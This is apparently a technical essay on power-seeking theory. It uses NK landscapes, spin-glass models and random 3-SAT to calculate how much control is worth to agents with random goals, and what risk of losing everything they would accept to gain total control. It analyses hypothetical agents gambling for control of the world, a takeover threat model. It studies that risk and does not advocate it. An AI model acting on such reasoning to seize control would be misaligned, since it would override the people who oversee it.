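Suppose there are 100 features, the contributions are standard normal, and the agent controls *m* features while chance sets the rest. The value of any single configuration then has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, whatever *K* is. Control only adds options, so it can't leave the agent worse off under any goal, and the prior affects only how much control helps.

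With *K* = 0, the agent gets the better of two normal draws for each feature it controls. The better draw averages 1/√π, or 0.564, so controlling *m* features is worth 0.564*m*.

With *K* = 99, an agent that sees the other features before choosing picks the best of 2^*m* independent values. In large systems, this averages about √(2 ln 2 × *Nm*), which gives 59 for 25 features and 118 for all 100. The exact averages are a little lower, at 55 and 115. If the agent has to choose *before* it sees the other features, it can only compare averages over everything chance might do, and these are nearly equal unless it controls almost everything:

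| Features controlled | *K* = 0 | *K* = 99, agent sees the rest first | *K* = 99, agent chooses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 14.1 | 55.2 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 28.2 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
| 90 | 50.8 | 109.2 | 3.4 |
| 99 | 55.9 | 114.7 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 56.4 | 115.3 | 115.3 |

Both kinds of goal make control valuable. But if the agent can see the other features, controlling the first quarter of the features gives nearly half the total benefit under the rugged goal (*K* = 99), compared with exactly a quarter under the additive goal (*K* = 0). An agent with the rugged goal would therefore risk less to gain control of the rest. If it controls 25 features and can gamble for all 100, losing all control if it fails, the gamble is worthwhile up to a 52% risk of failure, averaged over goals. With the additive goal, the limit is 75%.

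The conclusion reverses if the agent has to choose first. Controlling half the world is then worth nothing to an agent with the rugged goal, and the hundredth feature alone is worth 34. It would accept almost any risk to go from 25 features to 100, but would give up very little to go from 25 to 50. So interactions within a goal can make an agent easier or harder to satisfy with partial control, depending on how well it can observe and respond to what it doesn't control.

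Real goals are unlikely to be at either extreme. One easily calculated intermediate case divides the features into separate groups, with each feature depending on all the others in its group. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues call this the block model in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017). Each group behaves like a small landscape of independent values. With groups of ten features (*K* = 9), full control is worth 103, most of the 115 it is worth at *K* = 99.

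It then matters *which* features the agent controls. Controlling two complete groups of ten features is worth about 21, whether or not the agent sees the other groups. Controlling two features in each of the ten groups is worth about 33 if the agent sees the other features before setting its own, but only 2 if it doesn't. An agent that can't anticipate what others will do therefore has reason to want complete control of a few self-contained parts of the world rather than a little influence everywhere.

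Chen and Tang proved a more general result for the circular arrangement. If *K* grows in proportion to *N*, the best value per feature approaches the same 1.18 as in the random energy model, however small the proportion is. They also showed that there is an exponentially large set of configurations with nearly the best value, any two of which differ on about half their features. An agent with such a goal could be almost equally satisfied by a huge number of very different worlds.

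But it may not be able to move gradually from one to another. If each contribution depends on more than about 17% of the features, any path between two such configurations must change nearly half the features in a single step to keep the value close to the maximum. With weaker interactions, gradual paths exist at somewhat lower values.

### How many places there are to get stuck

So far the agent has always found the best configuration it could reach. With 100 features and *K* = 99, this would mean checking 2^100 configurations. Even a small *K* can make the problem hard. According to *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), Weinberger showed in 1996 that deciding whether the best value exceeds a given number is NP-complete for *K* of 3 or more. A method that solved every such problem quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems that most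 computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Particular arrangements can still be easy. If the features interact only within ten separate groups of ten, the agent only has to check 1,024 settings in each group.

An agent that can't find the best outcome might instead climb one improvement at a time, in which case local optima limit how well it does. The House of Cards calculation for 20 positions extends to any *N*. When all values are independent, the expected number of local optima is 2^*N*/(*N* + 1) for any continuous distribution. With ten features this is 93, and Pahujani and Krug's variance formula implies a standard deviation of only about 6. They add that the formula for the expected number largely settles the dispute between Wright and Fisher, because local optima become a smaller share of all configurations as dimensions are added, but their number still grows.

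The block model shows what happens in between. A local optimum within a group of *k* features is the best of *k* + 1 independent values, so one can calculate its average value exactly. For 100 features with normal contributions, the totals are:

| *K* | Best configuration | Average local optimum | Expected number of local optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 56 | 1 |
| 1 | 73 | 60 | 1.8 million |
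| 4 | 93 | 57 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9 | 103 | 50 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 99 | 115 | 25 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

Stronger interactions always raise the value of the best configuration, but once interactions are more than weak, strengthening them reduces the value of a typical local optimum. An agent that stops at the first local optimum it finds would do better with a slightly rugged goal than with an additive one, but much worse with a very rugged one.

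When *K* is small and the groups overlap, the number of local optima also depends on the distribution of the contributions. Most of the exact results are for *K* = 1 on a circle. Evans and Steinsaltz (2002) found that, with exponentially distributed contributions, the probability that a given configuration is a local optimum falls as e^(−0.575*N*). Durrett and Limic (2003) found e^(−0.550*N*) for the negative exponential distribution, in which most contributions are close to the maximum and a few are very bad. *More rigorous results on the Kauffman-Levin model of evolution* (Limic and Pemantle, 2004) gives e^(−0.589*N*) for an idealised distribution with such a heavy tail that the largest of several contributions always outweighs the rest combined.

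The small differences between these rates build up as the number of features grows. For 100 features, the rates imply about 135,000 local optima with exponential contributions, 1.6 million with negative exponential ones and 32,000 with the idealised heavy tail. Goals with occasional disasters have about twelve times as many local optima as goals with occasional windfalls. Limic and Pemantle's results suggest that the distribution matters much less when *K* is large.

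Which features interact can matter far more. Hwang and colleagues describe a star arrangement, in which *K* central features affect every contribution. Each of the other features affects only one contribution, except for one that also affects the central features' contributions. Once the central features are set, each of the others has a best setting that doesn't depend on the rest. With *K* = 9, there can therefore be at most 2⁹ = 512 local optima, however many features there are. The block model with the same *N* and *K* has about 5 × 10¹⁹.

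Yet the average correlation between configurations that differ on a given number of features is the same in both arrangements, so someone who knew only how similar the values of similar outcomes tend to be couldn't tell whether an agent with that goal would get stuck. A goal might plausibly resemble the star if a few large questions, such as whether a country is at war, determine what is worth having in most other respects. An agent with such a goal could try all 512 combinations of the central features and then set the others one by one.

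The number of interacting pairs also doesn't determine whether a landscape has more than one local optimum. If no two neighbours have equal values, a landscape with several local optima must contain a pair of features that each change from helpful to harmful when the other changes. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 are such a pair when feature 3 is 0. But such pairs don't guarantee a second optimum. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), cites a result that a large landscape can have a single peak even if almost every pair of features interacts in this way.

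### Where uphill walks end

Agents that climb don't choose local optima at random, so the averages above understate how well they do. Hwang and colleagues collect results for landscapes with independent values and a large number of features:

| Rule for choosing among improvements | Steps before stopping | Share of configurations that are still better |
|---|---|---|
| Take the largest | 1.7 | 0.40/*N* |
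| Take one at random | about ln *N* | 0.62/*N* |
| Take the smallest | *N*/2 | 1/*N* |

With 100 features and *K* = 99, an agent that takes improvements at random stops after about five steps, around the 99.4th percentile. Its configuration then has a value of about 25, while the best configuration has a value of 115. Under an additive goal, the same agent would make about 50 changes and always reach the best configuration, worth 56. The rugged goal can therefore give a perfect planner more than the additive goal does, but it gives a climbing agent less.

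Extra control is also worth less to a climber with a rugged goal. If it controls only 25 features and the others stay fixed, it ends around the 97.5th percentile, with a value of about 20. Controlling all 100 raises the value only to about 25. An agent that knew it would later search this way should accept at most about a 20% risk of losing everything in the earlier gamble for all 100 features, compared with 52% for a perfect planner.

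Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can still apply to such an agent if shuffling its goal redirects its search. However, the theorem counts which outcomes agents reach and doesn't show how much they would give up to reach them. The argument that rugged goals make agents take large risks for power therefore assumes both that the agents want things that are hard to find and that they are good at searching.

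Whether landscapes with moderate interactions are easier to navigate than those with completely independent values depends on what counts as success. Suppose an agent starts at the configuration that differs from the best one in every feature, and may take any number of uphill steps, including ones that reverse earlier changes. According to Hwang and colleagues, as the landscape grows, the probability that some uphill path leads to the best configuration approaches about 12% with independent values, but falls exponentially towards zero in most standard NK models with a fixed *K* of at least 1.

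A single pair of interacting features can stop an agent from reaching the best outcome by improving one feature at a time. Suppose cars can have their steering wheels on the left or the right, and the law can require driving on either side. If a mismatch is always worse than a match, whatever else is true of the world, no sequence of one-feature improvements can change both. The more features there are, the more likely it is that at least one such pair exists. The agent may still get most of what it wants, because the outcome it reaches can be nearly as good as the best one. An agent that can change both features at once doesn't have this problem, so control is valuable partly because it lets an agent make several changes together.

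### Measured landscapes

Biologists can now measure enough genotypes to compare real landscapes with these models. Early results suggested that evolution has few routes open to it. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues' review describes a 2006 study of five mutations in a bacterial resistance gene, in which only 18 of the 120 possible orders improved fitness at every step. In a more extreme example discussed by Pahujani and Krug, the part of the coronavirus spike protein that binds to human cells differs at 15 positions between the original strain and the Omicron BA.1 variant, and none of the roughly 1.3 trillion orders of making those changes increased binding strength at every step.

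But Omicron did evolve, and the researchers who made the measurements suggested that it spread because it evaded immunity, so binding strength was the wrong measure of fitness. An observer who misidentifies what an agent values could similarly conclude that the agent is stuck when it is making steady progress.

A much larger study found a landscape that was unexpectedly easy to climb. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) reported the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers varied nine DNA letters, which allows 262,144 combinations, and grew the bacteria in an antibiotic that targets the gene's product. The main connected part of the landscape had 514 peaks, most of them low, but in simulations more than 75% of evolving populations reached one of the 74 highest. A typical high peak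 could be reached by uphill steps from 69% of the variants in that part of the landscape.

*The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about 17,765 DNA sequences that a bacterial regulatory protein can bind to.

Papkou and colleagues estimated that a fully random landscape would have about as many peaks as theirs. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, found an error in this comparison. When they shuffled the measured values among the variants, the number of peaks rose from 514 to an average of 5,913. Shuffling only the variants with a working gene gave 1,487. So the real landscape was much smoother than a random one, which helps explain why it was easy to climb.

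Li and Zhang also examined five other measured landscapes. Each of the six had between 7% and 43% as many peaks as it did after shuffling. The share of simulated walks that ended on the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%, compared with about 25% in fully random landscapes. Real landscapes are therefore easier to climb than a model with independent values predicts, though how much easier varies greatly. They were no easier than equally rugged random landscapes with an overall slope towards one configuration, so they give no evidence of a special property that makes biology easy to search. All six are tiny compared with a whole genome, and Li and Zhang say it is unclear whether their findings apply at that scale.

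Structure other than an overall slope can also help a climber. In *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) assign random fitness values to phenotypes, such as a molecule's folded shape, instead of to individual genotypes. Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, so a population can move among them without losing fitness until it finds an improvement. A connected group of equivalent genotypes is a peak only if it is fitter than every neighbouring phenotype. The probability that a group is a peak is 1/4 if it has three neighbouring phenotypes and 1/100 if it has 99. If fitness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, peaks with three neighbours have an average fitness of 0.80 and those with 99 have an average of 0.99, so large groups with many neighbours are rarely low peaks.

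The same reasoning applies to goals that ignore most details of the world. If an agent doesn't care how the grains of sand lie, it can rearrange them without losing any value until it reaches an arrangement one step away from a better outcome. Under an independent prior over every arrangement, each of those moves would risk a worse outcome, so the prior would exaggerate how easily the agent gets stuck.

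## Which details of the goal distribution stop mattering in large systems?

In the NK model with few interactions per feature, the distribution of the random contributions could change the number of local optima twelvefold. A goal is less sensitive to the distribution when every feature interacts weakly with every other. If those interactions are independent, with mean zero and finite variance, the best value an agent can reach in a large system depends only on the variance.

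### A goal made of pairwise preferences

The standard model of this kind is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass, which the physicists David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced in 1975. The world has *N* features, each set to +1 or −1, and the value of a configuration σ is

*H*(σ) = (1/√*N*) × Σ *g*ᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ, summed over all pairs *i* < *j*.

The numbers *g*ᵢⱼ, called couplings, are independent standard normal variables. The agent wants features *i* and *j* to match if *g*ᵢⱼ is positive and to differ if it is negative. The factor 1/√*N* keeps the best value proportional to *N*.

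Panchenko (2014), in *Introduction to the SK model*, describes the same problem as a dean dividing *N* people into two groups, given how much each pair like or dislike each other. If Ann likes both Bob and Carl, but Bob and Carl dislike each other, no division satisfies all three preferences. With 10,000 people and equal chances of like and dislike, a random division leaves each person with about 2,500 people they dislike in their own group. The best division reduces this only to about 2,462 and satisfies 50.8% of the pairwise preferences.

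As *N* grows, the best value per feature approaches 0.7633. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's formula gives 0.798, which is too high. Giorgio Parisi found the correct formula several years later, and physicists used it to predict 0.7633. The formula takes a minimum over possible distributions of the overlap between two near-best outcomes. *Quantitative Parisi formulas and fluctuations in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) credits Francesco Guerra with proving half of the formula, an upper bound, and Michel Talagrand with proving all of it. Antonio Auffinger and Wei-Kuo Chen later proved a version that applies directly to the best value.

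This prior gives similar outcomes similar values. Panchenko (2012), in *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, shows that the correlation between the values of two outcomes is the square of their overlap, so an overlap of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.25. Independent normal values with the same variance would give a best value of 0.833 per feature, so the correlations lower the best value by about 8%.

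### Why the distribution of the preferences drops out

Carmona and Hu, in *Universality in Sherrington-Kirkpatrick's Spin Glass Model*, proved that the limit is the same for any independent couplings with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite average cube of their absolute value. The couplings can have different distributions, as long as those averages have a common upper bound. Chatterjee, in *A Simple Invariance Theorem*, showed that couplings with a common distribution don't need the condition on the cube. Physicists call this kind of result universality. If the variance is *v* instead of 1, the limit is 0.7633 × √*v*.

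Chatterjee's proof swaps the couplings one at a time, for example from normal values to coin flips of ±1:

1. The maximum is awkward to work with, because a small change in a coupling can make a different outcome best. Chatterjee therefore replaces it with a smooth approximation, (1/β) × log Σ e^(β × value), which exceeds the true maximum by at most *N* ln 2/β.
2. Swapping one coupling changes this quantity slightly. The first-order part of the change depends on the coupling's mean and the second-order part on its mean square. Both are the same before and after the swap, so on average only third-order effects remain.
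3. Each coupling enters with a factor of 1/√*N*, so its third-order effect is at most about β²/*N*^(3/2). With about *N*²/2 couplings, the total effect is at most about β²√*N*, or β²/√*N* per feature.
4. If β = *N*^(1/6), both errors per feature are of order *N*^(−1/6), which vanishes as *N* grows.

Carmona and Hu get the same error bound by a different method, gradually weakening one set of couplings while strengthening the other. The bound shrinks slowly as the number of features *N* grows. For a million features, *N*^(−1/6) is still 0.1, and the constant multiplying it is unknown.

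The argument works because no single coupling has much influence. An additive goal, Σ *h*ᵢσᵢ, has only *N* random weights, and each one alone decides how to set a feature. Its best value per feature is the average absolute size of a weight, which depends on the whole distribution:

| Distribution of the random numbers (mean 0, variance 1) | Additive goal, best value per feature | Pairwise goal, limiting best value per feature |
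|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 0.763 |
| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.763 |
| Normal | 0.798 | 0.763 |
| 0 with probability 99%, otherwise +10 or −10 | 0.1 | 0.763 |

The last row describes an agent that is indifferent to 99% of pairs and cares ten times as much about the rest. For pairwise goals in a large enough world, this makes no difference to the best value.

Because of universality, the risk that some agents would take for more control is also the same for every coupling distribution that the theorem covers. One example is the earlier agent that must set its own features before chance sets the others. Pairs that include a feature set by chance contribute nothing on average, so controlling a fraction *f* of a large system is worth 0.763 × *f*^(3/2) × *N*. Controlling a quarter of the features therefore gives 12.5% of the benefit of controlling them all. An agent with a quarter would accept up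 to an 87.5% risk of losing all control for a chance to control the whole system, compared with 75% under an additive goal.

When a goal adds up many small independent preferences, the value of a typical outcome is close to normally distributed, however those preferences are distributed. An observer who expects heavy-tailed outcome values therefore needs a reason to think the agent's goal isn't built this way. This is consistent with the earlier table of tails, where the distribution of outcome values greatly changed the acceptable risk, because that table treated the distribution as a free choice.

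The theorems concern the best value, so they don't establish where a step-by-step search will stop. *Empirical universality and non-universality of local dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2025) reports both universal and non-universal behaviour for local search.

### Nearly every goal has the same best value

The best value also barely varies from one random goal to another, a property called concentration. When the couplings are normally distributed, a general inequality for functions of normal variables limits the variance of the total best value to (*N* − 1)/2. For a million features, the total is about 763,000 and its standard deviation is at most 707, less than 0.1% of the total.

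The true variation is much smaller. Aronow and Lopatto proved that the variance lies between orders *N*^(4/15) and *N*^(7/15). If the unknown constants were 1, the standard deviation for a million features would be between 6 and 25. They also proved that the average best value per feature falls short of its limit by at most order *N*^(−2/3).

An average over goals, such as POWER, therefore describes nearly every individual goal in this model. The 87.5% limit on acceptable risk also applies to nearly every goal, since it depends only on ratios of concentrated quantities.

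Concentration requires the observer to be sure of the couplings' scale. If there is a 1% chance that all of a goal's couplings are 1,000 times larger, this shared factor makes the couplings dependent, and the theorems no longer apply to the mixture. The average best value per feature is then about 8.4, which isn't close to any individual goal's value.

### When a few preferences dominate

Pierre Cizeau and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud proposed a heavy-tailed version of the model in 1993. Each coupling has a random sign, and its absolute value exceeds *x* with probability *x*^(−α) for *x* ≥ 1. The variance is finite if α is above 2 and infinite otherwise. When it is finite, Chatterjee's theorem still applies, even if α is below 3 and Carmona and Hu's condition fails.

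In this range, each feature has weak couplings to most of the others and strong ones to only a few, as *Replica theory for Levy spin glasses* (2008) explains. *Ground States of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Spin Glass with Levy Bonds* (2011) reports that for α between 1 and 2, the sum of the unscaled couplings at the best outcome grows as *N*^(1 + 1/α), compared with *N*^(3/2) in the ordinary model. *Thermodynamics of the Lévy spin glass* (2010) found, using physicists' methods, that large-scale properties depend only on the couplings' scale and on α. This is a weaker form of universality, because the observer still has to know the tail of the distribution, though not the rest of it.

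Chen, Kim and Sen (2023) proved in *Some Rigorous Results on the Lévy Spin Glass Model* that for α between 1 and 2, the smoothed maximum per feature still approaches a fixed number after suitable rescaling. When α is below 1, it stays random however large the system is, and the rescaled total approaches the sum of the couplings' absolute sizes, so the agent can satisfy nearly all of its preferences by weight. Even an imperfect agent (one with a finite β) almost certainly satisfies a number of the strongest preferences that grows with the system. For α = 1/2, that number is nearly √*N*, or up to about a thousand in a world with a million features.

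It follows from their limit that, with α = 1/2, the single strongest preference contributes on average 63% of the best value of such a goal. An agent that controls the two features in that preference can already secure most of what it wants, and has much less to gain from controlling the other 999,998. The average best value over all such goals is infinite, so an average like POWER can't describe a typical goal.

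### Preferences that lean one way or depend on each other

A small bias in the couplings can matter more than their randomness. If the average coupling is *m* instead of 0, giving all features the same value adds *m*√*N*/2 per feature. With 10,000 features, an *m* of just 0.015 makes this addition roughly equal to the best outcome's value without the bias, which is 0.763 per feature. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) describes this "ferromagnetic" phase, in which features tend to take the same value.

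Dependence between couplings can have an even larger effect, even when it can't be detected by examining each coupling separately. Suppose every feature has a hidden random sign *s*ᵢ, and the coupling between *i* and *j* is *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ. Each coupling is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and any two are independent, so checking them in pairs wouldn't distinguish them from coin flips. But the agent can satisfy every preference at once by setting each feature to its hidden sign. The best value per feature is then about √*N*/2, which is 50 for 10,000 features, compared with 0.763 when all the couplings are independent.

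A goal might well have this form. In the dean's problem, it describes two camps whose members like each other and dislike everyone in the other camp. More generally, preferences that come from a few underlying concerns won't be independent, and the universality theorems don't apply to them. Researchers treat some dependent couplings as separate models. *Optimality of Glauber dynamics for general-purpose Ising model sampling* (2023), for example, studies couplings built from a random low-dimensional subspace, so that value depends on only a few combinations of features.

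### What the best outcomes of different goals have in common

Flipping the sign of every feature leaves all the products σᵢσⱼ unchanged, so the best outcomes of a pairwise goal come in opposite pairs. Comparisons between two goals therefore use the absolute value of the overlap between their best outcomes.

If two goals have independent normal couplings, the overlap between their best outcomes is practically zero. Reversing the signs of all couplings between any set of features and the remaining features gives an equally probable goal, whose best outcome is the old one with that set reversed. Every configuration is therefore equally likely to be best. For 10,000 features, the overlap is typically about plus or minus 0.01, so the two best outcomes agree on about 50.5% or 49.5% of features.

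Yet both agents would value control of the features almost equally, because concentration gives them nearly the same best value. If they favour the same first step, it is because the environment makes that step lead to more control. Their goals favour no particular feature or setting, so both agents would change their choice if the environment changed to make a different step lead to control.

A common influence on the goals creates another kind of agreement. Physicists model this as an external field, a term *h* × Σσᵢ that gives every goal the same preference for setting features to +1. Suppose the field is strong enough that each goal's best outcome has 80% of features at +1. The best outcomes of two otherwise independent goals then agree on 68% of features (0.8² + 0.2²), an overlap of 0.36. Agents with these goals would share some ends as well as means, and an observer could predict part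 of what they would do with control.

### Nearly equal goals with unrelated favourites

Two goals don't have to be independent for their best outcomes to have almost nothing in common. Physicists conjectured in the 1980s that a slight change to the couplings of a spin glass would rearrange its best configurations almost completely. They call this disorder chaos. Chatterjee (2009), in *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses*, gave the first proof for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. If one replaces a random fraction *p* of the couplings with new ones, and an imperfect agent chooses an outcome under each version of the goal, the average squared overlap is at most

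*C*(1 + β)/(*p* log *N*),

where *C* is a constant. For any fixed *p*, such as 1%, this falls to zero as *N* grows. The proof doesn't cover an agent that always finds the best outcome.

Chen, Handschy and Lerman (2016), in *On the energy landscape of the mixed even p-spin model*, proved chaos for the best outcomes themselves. If the values of two goals have a correlation *t* below 1, even 0.99, the probability that their best outcomes overlap by more than a given amount shrinks exponentially with *N*. With an external field, the overlap instead settles at a positive number that stays below a fixed limit less than 1, however close *t* is to 1. The chaos is then partial, because the best outcomes of nearly equal goals share some features but never almost all of them.

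| Result | Model for which it is proved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos for an imperfect agent | Normal couplings, no field | Chatterjee |
| Chaos for the best outcomes | Normal couplings among pairs or larger even-sized groups, with or without a field | Chen, Handschy and Lerman |
| Universal best value | Independent couplings with mean 0 and variance 1, identically distributed | Chatterjee |
| Domination by the strongest preferences | Power-law couplings with α below 1 | Chen, Kim and Sen |

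*Disorder chaos in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (2011) extended the result for imperfect agents to models with an external field. *Parisi formula, disorder chaos and fluctuation for the ground state energy* (2015) covers the best outcomes when features vary continuously on a sphere. *Disorder Chaos in Short-Range, Diluted, and Lévy Spin Glasses* (2024) covers models with fewer or heavier-tailed interactions.

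It is less clear how large a world must be for chaos to appear. With *p* = 1%, Chatterjee's bound carries no information until *N* exceeds about 10⁴³, even if *C* is 1. Aronow and Lopatto's result implies something much stronger, because with normal couplings the variance of the total best value equals

(*N* × average squared overlap − 1)/2,

where the average runs over all correlations *t* from 0 to 1. A small variance therefore requires a small overlap for nearly every *t*. If the unknown constants were 1, two goals with a correlation of 0.99 would have a typical overlap below 0.1 once there were about 30 million features.

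Because of chaos, an agent with almost the right goal would produce a world unrelated to the best one, but almost as good. Suppose goal B is goal A with a random 1% of its couplings redrawn. The best outcome under A keeps about 99% of its value from the unchanged couplings, and the redrawn ones add about zero because the outcome has no systematic relation to them. Under B, it is therefore worth about 99% as much as the best outcome. An agent with either goal would lose only about 1% of the benefit of control by living in the other agent's world.

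This is possible because a pairwise goal without a field, like an NK goal with strong interactions, has exponentially many very different outcomes with nearly the best value, as Chen, Handschy and Lerman proved. A small change to the goal changes which of them is best. An observer could then predict fairly well how satisfied an agent with control would be while having almost no idea what the world would look like.

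The effect of the same 1% change varies more if a few preferences dominate. With α = 1/2, the change leaves the strongest preference intact 99 times out of 100, so the two agents still agree about the pair of features that matters most. In the other 1% of cases, they may disagree about most of what either values.

Goals in which each feature interacts with only a few others also keep more in common after they are altered. In the Edwards-Anderson model, another spin glass from 1975, features interact only with their neighbours on a network. Chatterjee took the outcomes chosen under the original and altered goals and compared whether each interacting pair of features matches or differs. If the number of neighbours has a fixed limit, the two outcomes agree about these pairs more often than chance, by an amount that doesn't vanish as the network grows, even after a large change to the couplings.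 *Absence of σ-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses* (2026) concludes that changing a single coupling in such models can't make the whole best configuration less stable. Two agents with similar goals of this kind would agree more often about which neighbouring features match than about the features themselves. They could still disagree about nearly half the individual features, since a large region can reverse while most matches inside it stay the same.

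## Do limited goals call for more control?

The value of a spin-glass goal keeps rising as the agent gains control, until it controls everything. Many ordinary goals consist of conditions that an agent can meet completely, so they have a stopping point. An agent with such a goal may still need a great deal of control, depending mostly on how many conditions there are and whether all of them have to hold.

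### Goals as lists of conditions

Suppose the world has *n* variables, and an outcome sets each one to true or false. A clause is a condition that rules out one of the eight combinations of values for three variables. For example, "the door is locked, or the alarm is on, or someone is home" rules out only an empty house with an unlocked door and no alarm. The goal gives an outcome the value 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. Searching for an outcome with value 1 is known as the 3-SAT problem. Such an outcome is called a solution, and a list of clauses is satisfiable if it has a solution.

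In random 3-SAT, each clause involves three variables picked at random and rules out one of their eight combinations of values, also picked at random. The density is the number of clauses per variable. As a prior over goals, random 3-SAT treats all outcomes alike, because swapping true and false for any variable turns a goal into an equally probable one.

Any given outcome satisfies *m* random clauses with probability (7/8)^*m*, so the average number of solutions is 2^*n* × (7/8)^*m*. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 clauses, that is about 10^243 of the 10^301 possible outcomes. The average falls below 1 at 5.19 clauses per variable, but most goals become impossible to satisfy at about 4.27. With 4,500 clauses, nearly every goal has no solution, but the average is still about 10^40 because rare goals have vast numbers of solutions.

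### What is proved about the threshold

The satisfiability threshold is the density at which random formulas stop being satisfiable. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, recounts how long it took to prove that it exists. Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that for each clause size the threshold settles at a fixed number as the number of variables, *n*, grows, and proved this for clauses with two variables, where the threshold is 1. Ehud Friedgut later showed that the probability of a solution drops from near one to near zero over a narrowing range of densities, but the range could still have moved as *n* grew. The explicit bound on its width was also weak, at order *n*/log log *n* clauses, and Carenini (2026) notes that nobody had improved it in over 25 years. Ignoring the unknown constant, the bound for a billion variables is about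 a third of a clause per variable.

Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved that the threshold exists for all sufficiently large clause sizes and has the value physicists had predicted. In 2026 Carenini proved that it exists for every clause size of three or more, and shortly afterwards OpenAI published another proof, which an internal model had found.

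For three variables per clause, the predicted threshold is about 4.267. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that the threshold is no higher than the prediction, which they calculated as 4.26678. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, gives a lower bound of 3.52, which is much further from the prediction and comes from analyses of algorithms that find solutions. The exact figure therefore still depends on physicists' methods.

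Above the satisfiability threshold, complete control doesn't help an agent that needs every clause satisfied. Panchenko (2026) shows in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* that at any fixed clause density above the threshold, even the best outcome almost certainly violates at least some fixed share of the clauses.

### Clusters and frozen variables

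Physicists expect the solutions to fall into clusters as the density approaches the threshold. An agent can move within a cluster by changing a few variables at a time, but it has to change many at once to reach another cluster. *From one solution of a 3-satisfiability formula to a solution cluster* (2008) defines a variable as frozen within a cluster if it has the same setting in all of that cluster's solutions.

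Suppose a goal's only solutions are 0000, 0001, 1110 and 1111. These form two clusters, one starting with 000 and the other with 111. The first three variables are frozen within each cluster, but none is frozen across all solutions. If chance changes the first variable, the agent can still succeed by changing the second and third to match, which moves it to the other cluster, provided it controls both.

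*Exhaustive enumeration unveils clustering and freezing in random 3-SAT* (2008) investigates this by listing every solution of random formulas. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) estimates that every solution has frozen variables once the density passes 4.254 ± 0.009, just below the threshold.

Far fewer variables are frozen across *all* solutions, and Gamarnik explains that OpenAI's proof depends on this. When clauses are added one at a time, a new clause makes a satisfiable goal impossible only if all three of its variables are frozen at the combination of values it rules out. If *F* variables are frozen, this has probability (*F*/2*n*)³. The proof shows that *F* is at most of order *n*^(1/3), averaged over the number of clauses. The number of clauses at which a goal becomes impossible therefore varies little from one random goal to another. The proof combines this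 with a comparison between large formulas and pairs of smaller ones to show that the threshold converges.

With a million variables, *n*^(1/3) is only 100. Losing control of one variable makes a satisfiable goal impossible only if that variable is frozen at one value in every solution and chance sets it to a different value, so a typical goal can easily remain achievable after a single loss.

### Losing many variables at once

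Now take 1,000 variables and 1,000 random clauses, a density far below the threshold. Chance sets a fraction *f* of the variables, and the agent sees the result before setting the rest. A clause is already violated if chance has set all three of its variables, which has probability *f*³, and has given them the one forbidden combination, which has probability 1/8. The chance that no clause is already violated is therefore about e^(−1000*f*³/8). Here it is next to the same figure for a goal with only five clauses:

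| Share of variables set by chance | 1,000 clauses, none already violated | 5 clauses, none already violated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | over 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.995 |
| 50% | under one in a million | 0.92 |
| 100% | about 10^(−58) | 0.51 |

With full control, the agent could have satisfied the larger goal in about 10^243 ways. Despite having so many solutions, the goal fails if chance makes even one clause false.

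These figures are upper bounds on the agent's chance of satisfying the whole goal. At *f* = 0.2, for example, about 24 clauses have one variable left to set and can be satisfied by only one setting of it. About 16% of the time, two of these clauses require opposite settings of the same variable, which makes the goal impossible even if no clause is violated yet.

Such conflicts become negligible in large systems if the number of lost variables is of order *n*^(2/3). Basse-O'Connor, Overgaard and Skjøtt (2025), in *On the Regularity of Random 2-SAT and 3-SAT*, proved that for densities below 3.145, the goal then remains satisfiable with probability e^(−*mf*³/8) in the limit, where *m* is the number of clauses and *f* is the share of variables lost. An agent can lose about 18% of the variables and still have an even chance of success with 1,000 clauses, but only 1.8% with a million. If it loses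 a fixed share, however small, it will almost certainly fail at a large enough goal of this kind.

Losing variables does more harm when each condition involves two variables, because each lost variable can force the setting of another, which can force a third. Basse-O'Connor and colleagues showed that this effect grows as the density approaches the threshold of 1. If 1,000 of a million variables are set at random, their formula gives a 78% chance of success at a density of 0.5 but less than 1% at 0.95. With three variables per condition and a density of 1, it gives over 99.9%.

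The calculations assume that the agent finds a solution whenever one exists. This is reasonable at a density of 1, but *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019) notes that random formulas are hardest on average near the threshold. Worst-case guarantees are also changing. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines how large a formula must be before the new algorithm's guarantee beats those of older algorithms.

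### How much an agent would risk

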